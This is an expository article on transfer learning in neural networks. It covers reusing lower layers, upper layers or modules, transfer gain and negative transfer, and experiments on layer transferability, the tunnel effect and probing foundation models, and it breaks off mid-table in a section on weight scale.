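# Reusing lower layers or higher-level modules in transfer learning: what is inherited, and when transfer helps or hurts

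## What transfer learning reuses, and how its effect is measured

In transfer learning, part of a neural network trained on one task (the source task) becomes the starting point for learning another (the target task). It is usually used when the target task has few labelled examples. *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (Plested and Gedeon, 2022) describes a typical case, in which a network learns to classify the 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet 1K and then moves to a medical imaging task with only hundreds of labelled images. A large network trained only on the medical images would mostly fit noise, but training on the photographs first gives it weights that already respond to useful visual patterns.

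Different choices about which part of a network to reuse reflect different assumptions about what the source and target have in common. The standard practice is to keep the early layers, which detect simple features such as edges and textures, and retrain the later ones. One could also keep a computation from higher up and feed it new inputs, as a program calls an existing subroutine.

### Three ways to reuse a network

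A deep network is a chain of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers from the layer before and passes on a new list. Cut the chain anywhere and the network becomes a composition of two functions:

f(x) = g(h(x))

Here x is the input, h is the lower layers (those nearer the input), and g is the upper layers (those nearer the output). The formula doesn't specify where to divide the network. A twelve-layer network can be divided between layers in eleven places, and a finding about "the lower layers" may hold for one division but not another. The lower layers compute features, which are properties of the input that a unit or a direction inside the network responds to. The upper layers need those features in the exact format that h produces, and that format is the interface between h and g.

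In standard practice, an engineer copies h, replaces g with a new g′ that has random weights, and trains g′(h(x)) on the target task. The smallest such change replaces only the last layer, the prediction head. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how one language-model body can serve very different purposes with different heads. This approach assumes that target inputs resemble source inputs closely enough for the same features to be useful in a different task.

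Keeping g and relearning h makes the opposite assumption, that the inputs look different but need the same processing afterwards. For example, if h converts English reviews into a representation and g classifies them as favourable or not, French reviews would call for a new h′ and the old g. This is harder in one respect, because a new h′ has to produce representations that the existing g can use, whereas a new g′ can adapt to whatever h outputs. The format g requires is not written down anywhere, and if g stays fixed, h′ can learn it only from the error signal that comes back through g during training.

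The remaining option is to call a trained module inside a larger system. A module is a block of layers, a set of weights or a whole separate network that carries out an identifiable function. If m is a module, the larger system might compute c(x, m(u(x))), where u prepares the module's input and c uses its output. The module may come from the middle of the old network, so neither the first nor the last layers need to be kept. Subroutine reuse means using a module's computation in a new task by giving it new inputs. Keeping g is the special case in which the module extends to the old network's output.

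### What a module needs before a system can call it

Unlike a subroutine in a program, a piece of a trained network has no declared argument types and no line of code that calls it, so the new system has to supply both.

A reused module needs inputs in the format it was trained on. Matching the number of dimensions is easy, but the directions in that space must also represent what they did in the source network. Two networks that start from different random weights can learn similar features but store them along different directions, so a module moved from one to the other will generally produce useless output unless an extra layer translates between them.

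Something also has to decide when the module runs. *Modular Deep Learning*, a survey by Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023), calls this the routing function and separates it from the modules themselves and from the aggregation function, which combines the outputs when several modules run at once. Under fixed routing, a person who knows what each module does picks the modules for each task. One of the survey's examples is dependency parsing (working out which word in a sentence depends on which) in the Guaraní language. Researchers lacked the annotated Guaraní sentences to train a parser directly, so they trained one module for the language and another for parsing. Together, the two modules can parse Guaraní even though no training example combined the language with the task.

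Learned routing removes the need for that person, but Pfeiffer and colleagues list unstable training, overfitting and module collapse among the difficulties with it. A good module is useless if the router never learns to select it, so a modular system's failure on a new task does not by itself show that the module's computation was the wrong one to reuse.

### Frozen weights, fine-tuned weights and probes

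A layer reused from a trained network can be frozen or fine-tuned. A frozen layer's weights stay fixed while the rest of the network trains, whereas a fine-tuned layer starts from the copied weights and keeps changing as it trains on the target task. A gain from frozen layers has to come from the features they compute, but a gain from fine-tuned layers might have another cause, such as starting weights with a scale that makes training easier.

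Fine-tuning often changes the weights little, especially when the target dataset is orders of magnitude smaller than the source dataset. Plested and Gedeon point out that training on a small target set therefore helps preserve useful features but also does not fully undo unsuitable ones.

Researchers use a linear probe to test what information a layer's output contains. They freeze the network, take the vector h(x) that one layer produces, and fit a linear classifier, W·h(x) + b, to predict some property of the input. If the classifier is accurate on inputs it was not trained on, h(x) contains information about the property that a linear classifier can extract. The probe cannot show whether the network itself uses that information.

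Much of the recent evidence concerns transformers, the architecture behind large language models. A transformer's embedding layer is a table that turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector. A stack of blocks follows, each with two main parts. The first, the attention layer, moves information between positions. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) describes a version that compares the current position's query vector with the key vectors of that position and all earlier ones. The closeness of each match determines how much of the corresponding value vector to bring in. The second part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, then transforms the result at each position separately. Each part adds its output to its input. After the last block, the head multiplies the final vector by an output matrix to score every token in the vocabulary.

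A model's input and output layers do not always have separate weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that the output matrix is often the embedding table transposed. In such a model, anyone who relearns the embedding layer to replace the input side also changes the output side, unless they first give each side its own copy.

### Three meanings of "high-level"

People often call the upper layers high-level, but the term can refer to three properties that need not occur together. The first is position, meaning closeness to the output. The second is how abstract the content is, so "this message asks for a refund" is a higher-level feature than "this word ends in -ing". The third is control over what other parts do. Pfeiffer and colleagues give an example from hierarchical reinforcement learning, where an agent runs trained policies, called options, in different orders for different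 tasks. The component that chooses the next option is high-level in the sense of control, though it may be small and represent nothing very abstract.

In image classifiers, a layer's position is a fairly good guide to what it represents. A classifier outputs a category, so its features would be expected to grow more abstract up to the last layer. A language model, however, outputs a specific token, so after representing what a passage means, it has to convert that meaning into wording.

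In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) tested which layers hold abstract information, using an artificial grammar in which "abstract" has an exact meaning. The grammar has three stacked levels of hidden symbols. Parley trained small transformers to predict the last token of sentences generated from it, and probed each layer for the hidden symbols. Early in training, only the first few layers contributed to the prediction, using the neighbouring two or three tokens. By the end, the middle layers encoded the symbols highest in the grammar's tree, and the second half of the network refined the token prediction. With only eight symbols per level, the grammar is a clean but very small test case.

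Evidence from real language models supports this. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested the output of every layer in several models on 32 text classification, clustering and ranking tasks. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer beat the final one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often around mid-depth. Comparing the best of many layers with one fixed layer somewhat exaggerates the advantage, but chance alone would not repeatedly place the best layer near the middle. Skean and colleagues also found the same mid-depth compression in image transformers that predict an image piece by piece, which suggests that it is caused by the training objective rather than anything peculiar to language.

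In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones in eight models, which kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. From this and further experiments, they proposed that processing happens in four stages. The network integrates local information, builds features, turns those into candidate next tokens, and finally, in the last layers, sharpens the choice by removing features that only add noise. This fits a comparison with brain recordings in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026), where intermediate layers predicted neural responses to language better than the final, predictive layers did, and the two sets of layers differed more as models got better at prediction.

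Replacing the last two layers of a language model mostly replaces its machinery for choosing tokens, while the abstract content stays in the remaining layers. Keeping only the last few layers would preserve an output format and very little else. The abstract computations in a language model are probably in its middle layers, so reusing them requires a workable way to connect those layers to what comes before and after them.

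### Transfer gain and negative transfer

Measuring the effect of reuse takes a comparison between two runs. Let A be a learning algorithm, S the source data and T the target data available for training. A(S,T) is the model that the algorithm produces from both, and A(none,T) is the model that the same algorithm produces without the source. If P_T is performance on the target task, then:

transfer gain = P_T(A(S,T)) − P_T(A(none,T))

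Negative transfer is a transfer gain below zero. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, define it through risk instead of performance. The risk R_T of a model is its expected loss on an example drawn from the target distribution, so lower is better, and negative transfer occurs when:

R_T(A(S,T)) > R_T(A(none,T))

A network might reach 60% accuracy on the target task when trained from scratch, 66% with transfer from source 1, and 55% with transfer from source 2. The transfer gains are then +6 and −5 percentage points. With the error rate as the loss, the risk is 0.40 for the baseline, 0.34 with source 1, and 0.45 with source 2, so only source 2 satisfies the inequality. An accuracy of 55% may still be far above guessing, and a network can inherit and use something from the source yet do worse than it would have from scratch.

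Wang and colleagues require the same algorithm in both runs, because otherwise a difference between algorithms can be mistaken for an effect of the source. In the example, suppose a different method reaches 68% from the target data alone. Source 1 would then look harmful because the network that used it scored two points lower, even though source 1 raised that network's accuracy.

They also stress that negative transfer depends on the amount of labelled target data. With ten times as many target labels, the network in the example might reach 75% from scratch and 74% with source 1, so the gain from the same source would fall from +6 to −1. A reported gain therefore means little without the size of the target dataset. The gain also depends on the test data. A source can help on examples like those in the target training set and hurt on out-of-distribution data, which comes from a different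 distribution than the training data.

The comparison is not always possible, because computing the baseline's risk requires labelled target data, as Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020) note in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*. They name four things that can contribute to negative transfer: a large difference between the source and target distributions, an algorithm that does nothing to guard against harm, poor source data, and noisy or shifting target data. Wang and colleagues regard the difference in distributions as the root cause, and give an extreme case in which the source has the same inputs as the target but random labels. Such a source has nothing worth inheriting, and a learner that relies on it will almost surely do worse.

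Forgetting is a drop in performance on the source task after training on the target, so it is measured separately from transfer gain. If the network pretrained on source 1 scores 80% on the source task before fine-tuning and 50% after, it has lost 30 percentage points there, but its transfer gain is still +6. An engineer can prevent forgetting by freezing the lower layers and storing the old upper layers, but the gain may still be negative if the frozen features suit the target badly.

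### Early history

Psychologists studied transfer before neural networks existed. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles and then tested them on other shapes. The improvement carried over only in part, and they concluded that practice probably spreads only where two tasks share "identical elements". Stevo Bozinovski and Ante Fulgosi applied transfer to neural networks in 1976, using a simple letter classifier. Bozinovski (2020), in *Reminder of the First Paper on Transfer Learning in Neural Networks, 1976*, recounts later experiments on images of 7 by 5 pixels. After learning one terminal's alphabet, the network needed 178 trials to learn another's, compared with 395 from scratch. The experiments also showed negative transfer. The network needed two presentations to learn the letters A and B from scratch, but eight after it had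 learned E and F.

Those figures measure speed of learning, as did Pratt's work in the early 1990s. *Discriminability-Based Transfer between Neural Networks* rescaled source weights according to how useful they looked for the target. Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, measured accuracy and trained the tasks together instead of one after another. In a simulated driving problem, one network learned to steer while also predicting eight other quantities, such as the position of the road's edges, from a shared hidden layer. Its steering error was about 16% lower than that of the best network trained on steering alone with the same input images. All nine tasks shared the hidden layer and had separate outputs above it, an arrangement that standard practice still assumes. In 2014 Yosinski and colleagues tested it in a deep network by copying layers one depth at a time.

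## Experiments that keep a network's lower layers

By 2014 engineers often copied a network's early layers and retrained the rest, but they had few measurements of how well each layer transfers. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) set out to measure this. They started from the observation that networks trained on photographs almost always learn the same kind of first layer, which detects edges at different angles and patches of colour, whatever the dataset or training objective. The last layer has one output per class, so it must be specific to its task. Features must therefore change from general to specific somewhere in between.

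### Copying layers one depth at a time

Yosinski and colleagues split the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into two halves, A and B, each with 500 classes and about 645,000 images. They trained one eight-layer convolutional network on each half and called the two networks baseA and baseB. Then, for every depth n from 1 to 7, they built further networks with B as the target task:

- AnB takes its first n layers from baseA and keeps them frozen. The layers above start from random weights and train on B.
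- BnB is built the same way, but its first n layers come from baseB.
- AnB+ and BnB+ are versions in which the copied layers are fine-tuned along with the rest.

A3B, for example, has three frozen layers from A and five new layers trained on B.

BnB looks pointless, since it puts baseB's own layers back to work on baseB's own task, but the experiment depends on it. The copied features cannot be wrong for B, because training on B produced them. If BnB still falls short of baseB, the loss must come from cutting the network at layer n and relearning everything above the cut. The total loss from frozen transfer therefore splits into two parts:

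acc(baseB) − acc(AnB) = [acc(baseB) − acc(BnB)] + [acc(BnB) − acc(AnB)]

The first bracket is the cost of the cut, and the second is the cost of having features learned on A instead of B.

baseB classified 62.5% of its validation images correctly. Cutting after layer 1 or 2 cost nothing. Cuts from layer 3 onwards lowered accuracy, most of all at layers 4 and 5, and by layers 6 and 7 the loss had almost gone. Yosinski and colleagues explain this by co-adaptation. When neighbouring layers train together, they adjust to each other, so a feature in layer 4 may be useful only in combination with what layer 5 does to it. If layer 4 stays frozen while layer 5 restarts from random weights, gradient descent fails to find the matching half again, even though a good solution exists (baseB's original upper layers). Near the top there are only one or two layers to relearn, and that is easy enough. When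 the copied layers could also change, as in BnB+, the loss disappeared.

In the AnB networks, layers 1 and 2 transferred from A to B almost perfectly, layer 3 slightly less well, and layers 4 to 7 clearly worse. Subtracting the BnB results shows that most of the loss at layers 3 to 5 came from broken co-adaptation, while most of the loss at layers 6 and 7 came from features specialised to A's classes. The middle layers' features still suited B fairly well, and the main difficulty was training new layers to work with them. Specialisation was the main cause only at the top of the network, although people often cite the paper for the idea that it makes features steadily less transferable with depth.

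The most surprising result was that the AnB+ networks, whose copied layers were fine-tuned, beat baseB by 1.6% on average over all seven depths, and by 2.1% when they kept at least five layers. The target task had 645,000 images, so the gain did not come from reducing overfitting on a tiny dataset. Longer total training does not explain it either, because the BnB+ networks trained for just as long and AnB+ still beat them by 1.4% and 1.7% on the same two averages. Some effect of having seen A's images lasted through 450,000 further training steps. The experiment cannot establish whether the network inherited useful features or something less specific, such as a convenient scale of weights.

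Each network took nine and a half days to train on one graphics processor, so there were few runs per depth. The broad pattern is well supported, but differences between neighbouring layers are based on only a handful of networks.

### When the target is further from the source

Two random halves of ImageNet are very alike. The dataset has 13 kinds of cat, from tabby to cheetah, so each half gets six or seven, and high-level cat features learned on one half remain useful on the other. Yosinski and colleagues therefore made a second split whose sides were as different in meaning as they could make them, with 551 classes of man-made things on one side and 449 classes of natural things on the other. When almost all the layers were copied and frozen, accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points for transfer between random halves and by about 25 for transfer between man-made and natural classes.

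Lower layers transferred from even the distant source gave better accuracy than layers of random, untrained filters. Accuracy fell quickly as the first two layers were made random, and it was near chance with three or more. This baseline may be too weak, because the network with three random layers never converged in training and might have done so with other settings.

The direction of transfer matters as well. In *On the Transferability of Representations in Neural Networks Between Datasets and Tasks*, Fayek, Cavedon and Wu (2018) used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes) and SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street). They copied every layer except the output, froze the first few and fine-tuned the others. Because the upper layers started from the source weights rather than random ones, neighbouring layers that had adapted to each other were still together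 when fine-tuning began. Layers learned on either CIFAR dataset transferred better to the other datasets than layers learned on SVHN did. The SVHN network had trained on about 13 times as many images, so the larger training set did not make up for the narrower task. Telling ten digits apart probably requires few of the features that distinguish frogs from trucks.

Fayek and colleagues ran the same test between two speech tasks, recognising phonemes and a speaker's emotion, in two convolutional architectures. Transfer declined gradually with depth, and the curves for the two architectures were similar apart from a few outliers. The pair of tasks mattered more than the architecture. A "distance" between two tasks would not capture the asymmetry in the image results, because a distance is the same in both directions.

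All of these experiments keep the lower layers and replace or retrain the layers above them. A7B keeps layers 6 and 7 together with the five layers beneath them, so we can learn little from its performance loss about whether layers 6 and 7 would be useful on their own with new inputs. Yosinski and colleagues never tried a network with old upper layers and new lower ones, so the AnB curve is weak evidence against reusing upper layers.

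### Tasks with an adjustable correlation

The difference between "man-made" and "natural" is intuitive but hard to quantify. In *An empirical study of task and feature correlations*, Mohamud and Brink (2025) built pairs of tasks whose relationship they could set exactly, and began with a model small enough to work through by hand.

In its simplest form the input has two features, x₁ and x₂, with correlation α. The source label depends only on the first and the target label only on the second:

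P(source label = 1) = σ(x₁)  and  P(target label = 1) = σ(x₂)

The source network computes a single hidden number, h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and predicts σ(v·h), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Whoever reuses the network keeps w₁ and w₂ and can retrain only v.

If α is 0, training on the source drives w₂ to zero. The hidden number h then depends only on x₁, so no value of v can do better than chance on the target. As α approaches 1, the two weights become equal and h carries information about both labels. This happens even though the source label never depends directly on x₂, because the training objective penalizes large weights, and spreading the weight over two nearly identical inputs reduces the penalty. With a strong negative correlation, the unchanged network does worse than chance on the target, and retraining v fixes this by reversing its sign.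 In a larger version with many features on each side, all correlated with one another, even a weak correlation is enough for good transfer.

On this account, the transfer works because two properties happen to occur together in the data, even though the source network was never trained on anything like the target task. This suggests that a target network that uses x₁ as a stand-in for x₂ will go wrong on out-of-distribution data where the correlation between them is different.

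For deeper networks, Mohamud and Brink placed two digit images side by side. The source task is to name the left digit, and the target task is to name the right one. The parameter β controls how closely the tasks are related: with probability β the right digit belongs to the same class as the left, and otherwise it is random. The chance that both sides show a given digit, such as 3, is β/10 + (1 − β)/100. Subtracting the 1/100 expected from independent digits leaves a covariance of 9β/100. The variance of each label is 9/100, so the correlation is β.

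They then froze the lower layers up to some depth and retrained everything above. When they retrained only the output layer, target accuracy rose steadily with β. Retraining more layers improved accuracy further, by an amount that depended on β. When β was near 1, the deepest layers already held most of the information needed for the target task, so a new output layer was nearly enough. When β was near 0, the deeper layers had lost much of the information about the right-hand digit, so it was better to keep only the lowest layers and retrain the rest.

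Mohamud and Brink conjecture that the converse also holds, so a sharp fall in accuracy when only the last layers are retrained would indicate weakly correlated tasks. They did not test this on tasks whose correlation was unknown. The BnB networks are a reason for caution, because they lost accuracy when cut at layers 4 and 5 even though the source and target tasks were the same.

At β = 0 the left-hand task gives the source network no reason to represent the right-hand digit, so one would expect a target accuracy of 10%, which is chance. It was higher. Random starting weights explain part of this, because training never fully erases them and they pass on some information about every pixel. To remove that route, Mohamud and Brink set all the weights from the right half of the image to zero before training a fully connected source network. After they retrained only the output layer, the results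 were still above chance in all four combinations of handwritten digits and house numbers:

| Left digit (source) | Right digit (target) | Target accuracy at β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| handwritten | handwritten | about 49% |
| handwritten | house number | about 20% |
| house number | handwritten | about 69% |
| house number | house number | about 19% |

Mohamud and Brink attribute this to small disturbances of the weights during training. That is plausible because each gradient descent update to a first-layer unit adds a multiple of the current image to its weights. The weights on the right half gradually become a mixture of right-hand digits, which can act as crude templates. This would also explain why handwritten digits, which are clean and centred, transferred much better than house numbers. Convolutional networks can also transfer what they learn because they apply the same filters everywhere,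 so an edge detector learned on the left also works on the right.

However, accuracy can be above chance even when the transfer gain is negative. With random starting weights and β = 0, the source network correctly named the left digit of a handwritten pair 97.8% of the time. Naming the right digit is the mirror image of that task, so the same network trained from scratch should do about equally well. Compared with that expected accuracy, an accuracy of 49% is a transfer gain of roughly −49 percentage points.

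Mohamud and Brink also tried real photographs. They trained a network to tell dogs from cats, with about 94% accuracy, and applied it to four other pairs of classes without retraining. It separated both camels and cattle from beds well, but did slightly worse than chance at separating coffee from coins and coffee from bread. They attribute this to photographers tending to find dogs, camels and cattle outdoors, and cats and beds indoors. That may be right, but a camel also looks more like a dog than a bed does, and the test does not show whether the network relied on the background or the animal.

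### The tunnel effect

Fitting a linear probe to a layer takes much less computation than retraining everything above it, so a researcher can probe every layer of many networks and plot accuracy against depth. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Tunnel Effect* for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a similar dataset, and found that the networks seemed to divide into two parts.

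Masarczyk and colleagues call the lower part of the network the extractor and the remaining layers the tunnel. In the extractor, probe accuracy climbs from layer to layer. In VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, a probe on layer 7 reached 95% of the network's final accuracy on CIFAR-10. The tunnel added little accuracy but compressed the representation. They measured this compression by numerical rank, the number of singular values of the covariance matrix of a layer's outputs that exceed a thousandth of the largest. This roughly counts the directions along which the outputs vary noticeably. In the tunnel, the rank fell to roughly the number of classes. The representations of images from the same class formed a tight cluster, and the clusters moved apart.

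Such a representation works well for the source task but poorly for most others. If a network is trained to label every breed as "dog", a perfect tunnel would map all dogs to nearly the same point, and no later layer could recover the breed. Masarczyk and colleagues tested this with probes trained on ten CIFAR-100 classes that the CIFAR-10 networks had never seen. In most of their experiments, accuracy on the new classes peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and fell in the layers after it.

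The tunnel was longer when the source task had fewer classes and when the network had more layers. Fully connected networks of different depths all finished extracting features at about the fourth layer, and any further layers became part of the tunnel. The tunnel layers changed little during training, but resetting them to their initial weights badly hurt the network's performance.

Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, suspected that the effect had more to do with small datasets than with deep networks. Every image in the original experiments was 32 by 32 pixels. They trained 64 networks while varying the architecture, depth, image resolution, number of classes and data augmentation, and fitted 8,604 linear probes. They also changed the measure. Masarczyk and colleagues placed the start of the tunnel where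 source accuracy levels off, but in one of Harun and colleagues' networks that happened at layer 14 while accuracy on new datasets had been falling since layer 9. Their own measure compares two layers on the new dataset:

accuracy retained = 100 × (probe accuracy at the last layer before the output) / (probe accuracy at the best layer)

On average across eight new datasets, 39 of the 64 networks retained less than 80%, which Harun and colleagues class as a strong tunnel. Another 13 had a medium tunnel, 8 had a weak one, and 4 had a negligible one, retaining at least 95%. The proportion of strong tunnels depends on the networks they chose to train, many of them on deliberately limited data, so it doesn't indicate how common tunnels are in practice.

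The comparisons between matched networks are more useful. Augmenting the training images with random crops and mirroring raised the average accuracy retained from 64% to 78%. Spreading a fixed total of 10,000 training images over 100 classes instead of 10 greatly weakened the tunnel, but adding more images per class made little difference. Greater depth reduced the accuracy retained, from 89% in an 11-layer network to 69% in an otherwise similar 17-layer one. Higher resolution helped, but only slightly by this measure. Harun and colleagues then probed eight widely used models pretrained on the full ImageNet-1K dataset and found no tunnel in most of them and only a weak one in the two ResNet-50s.

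They therefore revised the hypothesis so that the extractor gets longer as the training data becomes more diverse, and with enough diversity there is no tunnel. This fits the evidence well. It also means that upper layers become useless for other tasks because they discard information the source task doesn't require, not simply because of their position. A source task with many varied classes requires more information, so the upper layers keep a lot of it.

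The two groups also disagree about whether upper layers can be exchanged between tasks, which is more directly relevant to reuse. Both trained a network on one set of classes and then on a second, saving the lower layers (the extractor) and the upper layers (the tunnel) after each task. They then combined the extractor saved after one task with the tunnel saved after the other. Masarczyk and colleagues used VGG-19 with five CIFAR-10 classes per task. Harun and colleagues used an 18-layer network with 50 ImageNet classes per task, at two image resolutions.

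| Extractor from | Tunnel from | Tested on | Masarczyk and colleagues | Harun and colleagues, 32 × 32 | Harun and colleagues, 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| task 1 | task 1 | task 1 | 92.0% | 64.0% | 74.4% |
| task 1 | task 2 | task 1 | 92.5% | 37.6% | 54.3% |
| task 2 | task 2 | task 2 | 93.9% | 68.2% | 78.0% |
| task 2 | task 1 | task 2 | 93.7% | 23.8% | 46.1% |

In the five-class experiment the tunnels were interchangeable, and Masarczyk and colleagues concluded that tunnels compress in the same way whatever the task. With 50 classes per task, swapping the tunnels lowered accuracy by between 20 and 44 percentage points. The number of classes is a likely reason for the difference. Masarczyk and colleagues found that a tunnel trained on more classes could be used for a task with fewer, but not the other way round. Separating five clusters is simple enough that upper layers trained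 to do it for one set of classes can do it for another. With 50 classes, how the upper layers separate them probably depends more on which classes they are.

Even the successful exchange is only modest evidence that upper layers can be reused as a subroutine. Training on task 2 started from the network trained on task 1, so the two tunnels have a common origin and take nearly the same input format. Neither group connected a tunnel to an extractor that had been trained separately from the start.

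### Probing every layer of a foundation model

Engineers now usually start from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data for use in many tasks. These models are rarely trained to sort inputs into a short list of classes, so the original tunnel hypothesis does not apply to them directly. In language models, however, a middle layer is again often better to reuse than the last one. Skean and colleagues attributed this mid-depth peak to the training objective, partly because of tests of five image transformers on ImageNet. In four of them, probe accuracy rose through to the last layers. It peaked in the middle only in AIM, the one autoregressive model, which predicts an image patch by patch as a language model predicts words.

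That conclusion is based on one image model, and the language results complicate it. BERT, which learns to predict hidden words from the rest of the sentence, showed little of the mid-depth compression found in autoregressive models. Its intermediate layers still performed better than its last one, so compression may contribute to the peak but cannot be the whole cause.

*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, November 2026), a much larger study, ran more than 144,000 probes on 15 vision models and nine language models. The probes read the signal at eight points in every block, the last of which is the block's output. In the language models, the best depth was between 50% and 70% of the way up, which agrees with Skean and colleagues. But changing the depth alone had little effect. Moving the probe from the last block's output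 to the output of the block at 60% depth changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 percentage points, depending on the model.

Skean and colleagues had reported advantages of 2% to 16%. The difference may come from the tasks. Odonnat and colleagues tested only classification, where a trained probe can give more weight to the useful directions and less to the others. Skean and colleagues also tested clustering and ranking, which use the distances between vectors as they are, so a few large, irrelevant directions hurt performance more.

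Odonnat and colleagues gained more by also changing where inside the block they placed the probe. At the same 60% depth, a probe on the vector entering the MLP layer, after its size is normalised, beat a probe on the last block's output in all nine models, by an average of 2.4 points. Normalising a vector adds no information about the text, so some of this gain probably comes from putting the vector in a format that suits a linear probe better.

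In the vision models, the best place to probe was most often in the last block. Choosing the probe's position well raised accuracy more on datasets that were harder for the models as a group, with a rank correlation of 0.87 across datasets. On CIFAR-10 images corrupted with noise or blur, the best depth moved lower as the corruption got worse. The gains were smaller in models pretrained on more data, as one would expect from Harun and colleagues' revised hypothesis, although Odonnat and colleagues point out that their models also differ in architecture and training objective. These results may also resolve a disagreement about DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. Skean and colleagues found its last layers best on ImageNet photographs, while Odonnat and colleagues found intermediate layers best on Quickdraw, a set of sketches.

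Across other kinds of model, transferable features are not found at a fixed fraction of the network's depth. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026) reports that one video model, PE-AV Large, recognised actions about 3 points better from its first video layer than from its last, whereas Qwen3-VL, which handles images and text, did best at its final layer. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) describes models for tabular data in which the number of dimensions in use grows over the early layers and shrinks later, though the strength and timing of this pattern vary between architectures.

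The best single layer also does not contain everything that the other layers do. *Vertical Fusion* (2026) compares probes on the 12 layers of a DINOv2 model. For 18% to 76% of the images that the last-layer probe got wrong, depending on the dataset, at least one earlier probe was right. These figures are upper limits that no practical system would reach, because they depend on picking the right probe for each image with hindsight, and with 11 earlier probes some correct answers will be luck.

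Probe results also depend on how the researcher summarises a layer's output before fitting the classifier. Fu, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Layer-Readout Interfaces in EEG Foundation Models*, tested this on five models of EEG, the electrical activity recorded from the scalp. Researchers commonly average a layer's output over all electrodes and moments, which loses information about where and when something happened. When Fu and colleagues chose a better summary, results from the last layer improved in all 15 combinations of model and task. Using an earlier layer then improved results further in 12 of the 15. So last layers had seemed weak partly because of how researchers summarised their output.

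In the same study, Fu and colleagues found a rare case of a pretrained last layer doing worse than no pretraining. They compared two pretrained encoders with untrained copies on a task that uses the brain's response to faces, where chance is 50%. The best pretrained layers scored about 74%, compared with about 70% for an untrained encoder. The last pretrained layers scored 69% and 64%, compared with 71% for the untrained last layer. Pretraining therefore helped or hurt depending on which layer the probe used.

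In Fu and colleagues' most encouraging result for reuse, the layer that worked best on one dataset beat the last layer on a different dataset of the same kind, such as a second collection of sleep recordings. This held in all ten comparisons, which covered two models and five pairs of datasets. For one model, the gain was about one point in the sleep test and nearly three in the test of imagined movement.

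### From probing a layer to training on it

A layer can do badly in a linear probe yet be an excellent starting point for three or four new nonlinear layers. A probe is even less informative about whether the middle layers' computation can be reused with different lower layers. High probe accuracy at mid-depth shows that the layers up to that point produce useful features from ordinary inputs, but testing whether the middle layers would work as well on signals from other lower layers requires attaching them to new ones.

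The advantage of intermediate layers also shrinks or disappears once the network is trained further. Odonnat and colleagues probed a vision model before and after fine-tuning it on the target data. When the target data was far from the pretraining data, accuracy peaked in the middle layers before fine-tuning, but rose steadily towards the top layer afterwards. Fu and colleagues adapted an EEG model with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices in each block. The last layer's score rose from 68.8% to 79.6%, slightly above the 78.6% of the intermediate layer that had been best before. The EEG result comes from one model on one dataset, but both studies suggest that the choice of layer matters most when the network isn't trained further.

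Anyone who can fine-tune a network has to choose which layers to train. *IRIS* (2026) tests this choice on vision transformers by starting LoRA adaptation at different depths and averaging performance over nine tasks. The best starting point was about a quarter of the way up in DINOv3 and about a tenth of the way up in AIMv2. If this holds more widely, only a small part at the bottom of a vision model is worth leaving unchanged for every task.

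The standard recipe fits language models less well. *LLaMAX2* (2025) compares sets of layers to train for translation and gets the best results from training the bottom four and the top fifteen while keeping the middle fixed. Those numbers came from a search and may not carry over to other models. Keeping the middle fixed still makes sense, because translation changes the language at the input and output more than it changes the meaning in between. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports that in preference training of Llama-3.1-8B, tuning the bottom layers brings larger gains than tuning the top ones.

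Co-adaptation still limits which layers can be moved between networks. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) reports that a text model trained to fill in hidden words improved after switching to next-word prediction for a while and then back. The improvement depended on training the low layers during the detour, while freezing the middle layers made no difference. But copying the low layers from a model trained on next-word prediction into one that had only ever filled in hidden words produced a model with worse representations than either original. Its middle and upper layers had adapted to different low layers and, unlike the new layers in an AnB network, were not trained further after the transplant.

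## Experiments on what a fine-tuned network inherits

The gain that Yosinski and colleagues got from fine-tuning copied layers may have come from useful features or from a convenient scale of weights, since copying transfers both. It also transfers the directions along which the source network stored its features, and any faults that network learned. Researchers have tried to separate these properties by destroying one and keeping the rest, or by fine-tuning several networks from the same weights and comparing them.

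### Weight scale without the features

Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Transfusion*, tested the standard method of fine-tuning ImageNet networks on medical images, which look very different from ImageNet photographs. A photograph usually has one large subject, while a doctor examining a retina looks for details such as tiny red dots. They used about 250,000 retina images and measured AUC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen diseased eye higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, reached 96.7% with transfer and 96.4% when trained from scratch. Four much smaller networks gained at most 0.1 points from transfer. On chest X-rays, transfer helped with some diseases and slightly hurt with others.

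With only 5,000 retina images, ResNet-50 gained more from transfer, rising from 92.2% to 94.6%. But a network about a third of its size reached 93.6% from scratch and gained only 0.3 points from transfer. Much of ResNet-50's gain therefore compensated for the network being too large for the data.

To see how much of the benefit depended on features, Raghu and colleagues replaced every pretrained weight in a layer with a random draw from a normal distribution that had the same mean and variance as that layer's pretrained weights. This keeps the scale of the weights and destroys every feature. ResNet-50 still learned faster than from the usual random weights, and with little data it also ended up more accurate:

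| Retina images used for training | Usual random weights | Random weights at pretrained scale | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
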